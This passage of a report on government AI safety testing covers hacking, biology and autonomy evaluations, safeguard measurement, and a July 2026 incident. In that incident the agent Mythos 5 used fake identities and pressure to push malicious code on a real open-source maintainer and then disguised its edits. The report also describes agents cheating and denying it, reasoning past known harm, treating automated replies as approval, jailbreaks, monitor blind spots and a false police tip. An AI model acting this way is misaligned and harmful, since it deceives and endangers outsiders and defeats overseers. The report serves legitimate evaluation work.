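A newer version of Mythos Preview superseded that result about a month later. AISI announced in May that it had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that no model had passed Cooling Tower before. AISI now plans to add active defenders and security software to its simulations,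 because undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish between strong models.

The British and American institutes jointly used The Last Ones in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). An attacker who can run the model a hundred times will care more about that success rate than about the average. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by the end of that month. Kimi K3 was the first model intended for public download to complete the attack, only about three months after the first model of any kind did so. Anthropic kept that earlier model under restricted access.

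Vulnerability discovery, or finding flaws that nobody has yet reported, is the hardest hacking skill to score. Testers know the answer in a practice challenge because they planted the flaw, but nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software, so testers cannot calculate what share of them a model found. They also have to get any real flaw fixed before they publish details. AISI says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself in controlled tests, and AISI intends to track how AI-led searches perform on real systems.

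ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, avoids the problem by starting after a flaw has been discovered. The model is given one of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, together with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Partial successes earn marks. The top result is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. This tests a realistic danger, since attackers do study published patches to hit people who have not updated yet, but it measures little of a model's ability to find new flaws. For judging danger, the number of flaws on which a model achieves arbitrary code execution is more useful than its percentage score. Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever achieving it, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

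### Biology and chemistry

In a hacking test, a model can carry out a harmless version of the whole attack. Nobody can responsibly do that with a biological or chemical weapon, so testers use safer tasks that call for similar skills to measure whether a model can provide the knowledge and help a person would need at particular stages. They also consider different threat models, including a beginner who lacks the knowledge to start and a trained scientist who would finish sooner with constant help from a model.

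AISI tests models' knowledge with two private sets of open-ended questions, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. They cover laboratory technique, experiment design and how to read the output of scientific software. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. According to the AISI trends report, models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61% against 38%. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the best models beat the experts by almost 90%.

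Experts do not score very well on hard questions outside their own speciality, and in real life they could ask a colleague, so outscoring them does not show that a model could guide someone through a complete project. AISI therefore also uses longer tasks, in which the model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure. AISI marks the instructions out of ten, and any that score below five lack an essential component. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024, and laboratory trials of a selection confirmed that they could work. In 2025, models were worse at a related design task. They could find the pieces in public databases but struggled to combine them into a finished design.

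Uplift studies are the most relevant tests because they estimate how much more a person can do with a model than without it. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure, some using frontier models and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the two groups' success rates. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the other group at about 34%, which is 3.4 times the rate.

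In 2025, Active Site ran a study in a working laboratory and found that AI models did not make novices more successful. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. This is a simpler explanation than the common one, that novices lack "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. Models from 2026 were more accurate on the same kind of question. If bad advice was a large part of the reason for the reassuring 2025 result, that result probably no longer holds, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with newer models.

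AISI's own laboratory studies are less reassuring. The institute reports that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is only a correlation, and people who ask more questions may also be more careful workers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to protect them. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, focuses instead on the gap between test scores and an estimate of actual danger. Both points can be true, because high test scores and a beginner's lack of practice are both weak evidence about whether a beginner could cause a disaster.

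The American centre has published less on this subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a set of sensitive biology questions, but CAISI marked only whether the Chinese model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. A model that confidently gave detailed but useless instructions would have looked worse on this test than one that gave a short, correct hint. Agreed methods are only now emerging. NIST took comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 2026. It did not publish its draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, until 24 November 2026.

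### Autonomy and AI research

Tests of autonomy cover harm that a model could cause without anyone misusing it. A model might copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, or do so much AI research by itself that people can no longer follow how new models are made. Both would require long stretches of work without help, so testers often measure ability by how long a task would take a skilled person. The best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and more than 40% by mid-2025.

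Those figures are now old, and the trend has sped up. The trends report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 AISI wrote that this length had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded even the earlier trends. Part of the measured progress depends on how much computing testers allow, however. Another AISI study that summer found that raising the cap changed both the models' scores and how fast the most capable models seemed to improve.

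AISI tests for self-replication with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which include getting through a bank's identity checks, renting computers from a cloud provider and installing a copy of a model on a new machine. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computers, and worst at copying themselves and staying in place afterwards. To escape in reality, a model would have to complete all the stages in a row. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid notice. AISI stresses that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones.

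CAISI tests models on long software tasks with PortBench, a private benchmark it built. A model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview's programs passed 80% of these tests and GLM-5.2's passed 42%. The task resembles real engineering work, but the original program shows exactly what the new one should do. Research offers no such reference, so a model could excel at PortBench without being able to choose a promising experiment.

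AISI's tests include simplified AI research tasks. In October 2026 it also published a study of whether coding agents could re-create specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. The study combines AI research and biology, which institutes usually test separately. Some scientists restrict access to their most sensitive tools, but this offers little protection if an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper describing it.

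### Why testers switch off safeguards

The institutes prefer to run capability tests on versions of a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. AISI has found that a good jailbreak gets forbidden answers almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Testing a model without safeguards therefore gives a fair picture of what the public version can do for someone who bypasses its safeguards or steals its weights.

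"Safeguards removed" can mean several things. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI says that it disabled the system-level safeguards of the American models it used for comparison. These safeguards are separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. The model-level safeguards, meaning a model's trained tendency to refuse, stayed on. CAISI did not test versions with that tendency removed, although this is a known technique that anyone can try on an open model. A model might therefore have refused some tasks it could have done, and the scores could understate what a skilled misuser would get.

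Switching off the filters also makes comparisons fairer, because a downloaded Chinese model comes without any. But the resulting scores overstate what most customers could do with the American models. Readers of a capability report also need the results of safeguard tests before they conclude that a public product is dangerous.

### What a government can add to a company's tests

Developers know their own models best and have far more computing power than any institute. A government's clearest advantage over them is its knowledge of enemies. AISI pointed out in 2024 that working out how an attack might happen often requires secret information about particular groups and methods, and a company cannot write a realistic test for a threat it doesn't know about. The US splits this work awkwardly between agencies. NIST describes the centre's own evaluations as unclassified and expects the centre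 to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, which hold much of the secret information.

The government has kept more than the test questions secret. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, September 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy used a freedom of information request and a lawsuit to get 132 pages of records about the government's framework for frontier models. Marcus says the records reveal the framework only "very partly". Test questions about weapons should stay secret, but that does not justify hiding who runs the tests, how they choose thresholds or what happens after a bad result.

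A government can also give every company the same test under the same conditions. CAISI (2026) did this in April with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, using nine sets of tasks in five fields. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of software problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which no developer could have used to prepare its model, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

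To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assumes that each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and that the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method is convenient, but it treats ability as a single quantity, and models have particular strengths. The GLM-5.2 report gives these scores:

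| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 57% | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| CTF-Archive (single hacking challenges) | 66% | 71% | 48% | 39% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 80% | 78% | 61% | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 90% | 81% | 87% | 75% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview perform about equally on single hacking challenges, given the margins of error, but Mythos Preview is much better at building attacks. A reader who saw only one of those rows would misjudge how the two models compare.

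AISI's test bears on a dispute over whether Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had not caused a catastrophe. A company can have reasons to overstate a model's danger as well as to hide it, because danger can make the model look impressive. AISI's test was useful because AISI had no model to sell. AISI confirmed a large advance in hacking ability, but made clear that the simulated company in the test had no defenders. The sceptics' second point is weaker, since safeguards or luck may explain the absence of a catastrophe better than a lack of ability does.

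Government testers have interests too. CAISI is supposed to promote American technology, and the American AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as CAISI noted when it tested DeepSeek in 2025. It might therefore be expected to rate Chinese models poorly. However, its results have some independent support. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and the AI Security Institute reached the same conclusion with its own narrow hacking tasks. Agreement between two governments is better evidence than either report alone, though the two institutes work closely together and could share blind spots.

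### What pre-release tests usually leave out

Government tests before release seldom cover bias, leaks of personal data, persuasion or effects on users' mental health. In 2024 AISI did list effects on society among its testing priorities, including whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice was safe. It still researches some of these subjects. It published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025, and in 2026 it studied why models tell users what they want to hear and whether they admit to being AI when asked. But this research is mostly about how AI affects people in general, and developers would not normally wait for the results before launching a model.

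One argument for a wider scope is the number of users affected. More than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to the AISI trends report, while very few will ever try to make a weapon. A small defect in how a model responds to a lonely or suicidal person could do harm in millions of conversations. The institute may also be the only public body that sees a model before launch, when changes are easiest to make. A data protection regulator who finds a leak six months later can order a remedy but cannot retrieve personal details that others have already copied. The American centre's focus on "demonstrable risks" is open to challenge, since harm to vulnerable users is arguably easier to demonstrate today than an AI-assisted biological attack.

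Defenders of a narrow scope can answer that an institute has few expert staff and should assign them to preventing the worst outcomes. Its access to secret intelligence helps it test weapons knowledge, but is almost no help in testing whether a model is rude to teenagers. AISI gave similar reasons in 2024, saying that it concentrated on the harms with the greatest potential scale, where government had special expertise, and avoided repeating other people's work. Defenders can also argue that because people disagree about what counts as a biased answer on abortion or immigration, an institute that ruled on such questions could lose the trust of the next government, and with it the ability to test for things that nearly everyone wants to prevent.

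Time is another constraint. Automated tests for bias or leaks of personal data take perhaps a few days. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, so a 30-day window would be too short to study it properly. Persuasion is already partly a security matter, because a foreign government could use a persuasive model to influence an election.

A sensible division of work would keep the institute's scarce specialists on weapons, hacking and autonomy, and add inexpensive automated checks for privacy and bias to the first tier of testing. Another regulator could set those checks and judge the results, which would keep the institute out of most of the political arguments. Studies of mental health should start with volunteers before release where possible and continue afterwards among ordinary users, and the developer should be required to share data. Without that requirement, leaving mental health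 out of pre-release testing would probably mean that nobody tested for it properly.

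## Testing safeguards and the model's own conduct

A model's protections determine how much of a dangerous ability an ordinary customer could reach, and testers examine them separately from the model's capabilities. Testers also need to know what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. AISI got evidence about this by accident in July 2026, when a model it was testing for hacking ability attacked real people.

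### Layers of protection

Developers usually protect a model in several layers. They decide who may use it, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and run classifiers, which are separate filters that testers often switch off for capability tests. They also close accounts and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

The mix of safeguards varies between products. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers it builds into Fable 5, its generally available sibling model. With Mythos 5, Anthropic relies much more on choosing its customers well.

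Layers of safeguards add the most protection when they miss different requests. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1% if their misses were unrelated. But a request that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too, so testers need to try the complete product and not just multiply the miss rates of its parts.

### How testers express the strength of safeguards

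The simplest measure of a product's safeguards is the share of harmful requests it refuses, but this figure is easy to overrate. If a product refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that watches for repeated attempts may close the account long before the hundredth. The refusal rate therefore means little unless evaluators also test the monitoring.

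A product could also score 100% by refusing everything, so testers count how often it refuses harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Some of those harmless requests would come from people defending against attacks. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, analysed an attack on its systems by OpenAI's models, it was hindered by the guardrails of American models and used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 instead.

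Expert hours, the time a skilled team needs to find a way past the protections, are closer to what an attacker would care about. They depend on who is on the team and how much the developer tells them. They also measure only the time needed for discovery. Once somebody publishes a working trick, the next person may need only a few minutes. Time to repair, from a tester's report to a working fix, therefore matters too. Testers have to try again after the fix because a patch that blocks one wording may not block close variants.

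AISI's trends report compares two models released six months apart to show how the expert time needed to find jailbreaks grew during 2025. Testers took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. Seven hours would deter a casual user, but not necessarily a determined group, for whom it is a working day.

AISI's best-known tests of autumn 2026 did not extend that series, because its staff ran them with the classifiers switched off. One of them exposed a weakness in monitoring. Some developers use a second AI model to read an agent's reasoning and flag trouble. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in an earlier incident, because the model had reasoned its way to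 an innocent explanation of its actions. Safeguards against human misuse may therefore have become stronger while monitoring of the model itself became less dependable.

### What a conduct test involves

In a conduct test, the model gets an ordinary task in a simulated setting, and testers record whether it oversteps. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as still at an early stage. They are harder to design than capability tests, in which testers can coax the model and retry because one success proves the ability. Coaxing spoils a conduct test, and one clean run proves very little, so testers need many scenarios and repetitions.

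Results also depend on whether sabotage is already under way when a test begins. The AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But Mythos Preview continued existing sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6 did. The institute called the absence of spontaneous sabotage encouraging but not conclusive, because it had tried a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised them as tests.

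Capability tests also produce evidence about a model's conduct. AISI counts an agent as cheating when it takes a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. In the hacking tests that Axios described in July, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers questioned them afterwards, the models often failed to admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating in a closed test mainly makes the score unreliable, but AISI's July test was connected to the internet.

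### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, seven models made a total of 122 attempts to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices were common practice.

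On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

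The agent, Mythos 5, was attempting a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target might use. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code.

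One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. AISI had treated the 122 runs as separate, but a shared internet connection allowed one run to influence another. This would have been a flaw in the experiment even if nobody outside had been involved.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but its margin of safety was small. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. Neither was involved in the experiment, and AISI had no technical barrier between them and the agent.

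The task itself contributed to the agents' overstepping. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI says it had not been clear before that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

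AISI had opened the connection itself, so the agents did not break out of their test environment. The public also cannot buy a model in the configuration involved in the incident. This is less reassuring for the organisations invited to use Mythos 5, which iTnews reports receive it without Fable 5's classifiers.

### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

AISI then built a conduct test to check for the same behaviour without endangering anyone. It ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and published the result on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), explains the method. A tool called Petri has one AI model simulate the whole environment. When the agent under test runs a command or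 visits a website, the other model writes a realistic reply, and nothing reaches a real network.

The team ran 100 scenarios five times each, for about 500 runs. Each scenario gave the agent a hard hacking challenge with a stated target, a record of failed attempts, and internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which the team tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

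These percentages do not describe everyday use, because the team wrote scenarios that it expected to bring out the behaviour, and the classifiers missing from the tests would probably have blocked much of it. But some runs ended before the agent had finished its preparations, so longer runs might have produced higher figures. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate, and it shows the behaviour becoming more common over successive OpenAI releases. This comparison also calls for some caution, because Astra was more likely to say that its surroundings looked simulated.

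Closer study of the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour found that Astra asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time it received the same automatic reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The older models never asked. Asking is a good habit, but it protects nobody if the software around the agent encourages it to proceed whatever it asks. Developers who run agents unattended could easily fix this by making the automatic reply a refusal.

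A clearer instruction made the full attack much less common but did not eliminate it. Without the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", Astra carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When Souly and colleagues added that sentence, Astra still did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%), even though the instructions plainly ruled it out.

### The October investigation

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident. AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it sincerely believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. In July the model had called the people it was targeting "personas".

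When an agent's history grows too long during a task, software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with Petri supplying the replies, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information.

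With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, and even then it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. In this experiment, a prohibition restrained the model far better than knowledge of the harm did. That is worrying because nobody can write a prohibition for every harmful shortcut in advance.

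Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently continued an attack that they had said would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, even if the model did not complete the attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

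Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it concluded that the environment must be artificial because the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never direct it at a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. That argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which is what the model needed to establish. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks encourages it, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

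The same report extends the September simulation to eight models. Its figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are slightly higher than the earlier ones, and it used three runs per scenario for Astra instead of five.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the rules or harmful |
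| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows different reasons for the zeros. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it could not see how to succeed, so it might have attacked an easier target, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was off limits. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

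Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine of the Mythos 5 runs that went wrong and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why its successors did better. AISI is not confident that better training explains the improvement, because the newer models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested.

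Neither organisation is a neutral judge, because Anthropic made the model and AISI chose the conditions in which it misbehaved. They exchanged findings, and a small group of researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an independent review.

### Running tests without hurting anyone

The July incident showed that a dangerous-capability test can itself be a hazard, because it combines a very capable model, weakened protections and a difficult goal. Testers had long thought of these tests as a way to find hazards before they reached the public. Anthropic had already encountered the same problem in a different way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests built by one partner. In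 the partner's setup, the models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes these cases from AISI's, where the connection was deliberate. The difference matters little to the people affected, and testers have to guard against both kinds of incident.

The safest option is to simulate everything, as AISI did with Astra. This makes tests somewhat less realistic, and models may behave differently once they notice the simulation. If a test needs outside tools, testers can often copy them onto the closed network or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute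 had tightened internet controls, started monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs them, and that it could now resume most of its testing. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, whereas before it was the default for this kind of work.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but took the blunter approach of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A suspension is easy to enforce and hard to misconfigure, but it would be a poor permanent rule because customers will give the same models internet access, and someone should observe how the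 models use it before then.

Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It advises testers to give agents few permissions and short-lived passwords, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The experiments with Mythos 5 and Astra support that warning, because a direct prohibition sharply reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them in either case.

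Live monitoring matters because searching old records is slow and unreliable, and even a perfect search finds incidents only after they have happened. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of its four incidents but missed a set that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

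AISI handled notification fairly well. A week after the discovery, and before publishing, it told GitHub what had happened, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users it had dealt with. Anthropic was slower in one of the cases it disclosed in October. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, published by Fortune in October, reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false lead in a murder case is an example of harm that gets worse while a company is still investigating.

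Responsibility is less settled, and The Record reported that the summer's incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure across the industry. In the July case, AISI opened the internet connection, wrote the prompt and alone could stop the runs, so it had the main duty to protect outsiders, as it largely accepts in its report. Anthropic remains answerable for having trained a model that deceived strangers to finish an exercise. A maintainer who had lost data would have struggled to know whether to pursue AISI or Anthropic. Testing agreements could settle much of this in advance by naming who may switch off each safeguard, who watches the run, who tells the people affected and how quickly, and who pays them if something goes wrong.

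## Judging how much the test results show

AISI's July incident left little doubt about what Mythos 5 could do. Most test results are less clear. When a model fails a task or behaves well, someone has to decide how much that proves.

Finding a dangerous ability is usually stronger evidence than failing to find one. One complete attack on a simulated network shows that a model can carry out such an attack. Ten failed attempts may mean that it can't, or that the testers gave it poor tools or stopped too early. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability in 70% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm for 5% of the models that don't. An institute that starts with even odds should put the chance that a model has the ability at about 93% after a positive result and about 24% after a negative one. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models, a negative result would bring the chance down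 to about 1%, so an institute that wants to rely on negative results needs tests that miss few dangerous models.

Positive results need checking too, because a model may have cheated or seen the answer during training.

### Where the errors come from

Weak elicitation is the most basic problem. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out nearly everything a well-motivated attacker could. Attackers have months to experiment after a release, and they can copy one another's methods. Uneven effort also distorts comparisons between models, since one may look less capable only because testers spent less time on it.

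A model might also underperform on purpose. When the non-profit evaluator METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. These checks depend on the developer answering honestly and on the model's reasoning being readable to people.

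Time is often short as well. METR's standard software evaluation involves roughly 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had days where they once had weeks, and that researchers often shared a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both problems to access being voluntary, which means testers have to stay on a company's "good side".

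Because time is short, AISI does as much work as possible before it receives the model. Its staff design the tests, get them approved and draft the report, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. This also makes it harder to pick the most convenient results afterwards, but the plan may not cover an ability that nobody expected.

Old test questions can hide a model's improvement or exaggerate its ability. When the best models score near the maximum, the test is saturated and cannot distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. If a developer has accidentally or deliberately trained a model on leaked questions, the model looks more capable than it is. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

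Replacing the questions is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. The attempts alone would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a client wanted a realistic hacking test using serious software flaws that nobody had published. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

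The version that testers examine may also differ from the one that the public gets. AISI has considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the final product, but regards how similar they must be as an unsolved question. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants outside testing to start during training, because a capable model with bad goals could do harm before its release. Testing during training would catch problems earlier but leave more time for the model to change afterwards. The sensible compromise is to test early and repeat a sample of the tests on the final version.

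Even if the tested system matches the product exactly, it stops matching when the product changes. AISI lists several changes that could justify a new test, including adding web search, links to other software, a longer memory for text or a service that lets customers retrain the model. Outsiders can also publish better agent software that improves a model's performance without any change by its developer. A test report should therefore name the changes that would make its findings out of date.

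### What clean runs can rule out

Some of this uncertainty has a simple formula. If a bad event has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

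*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n test runs without a bad event, the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad events is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%, and at that rate a million uses would produce about 10,000 bad events. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 clean runs are not enough to show it. Bringing the limit down to one in a million would take about three million clean runs, which is not feasible when each test takes hours.

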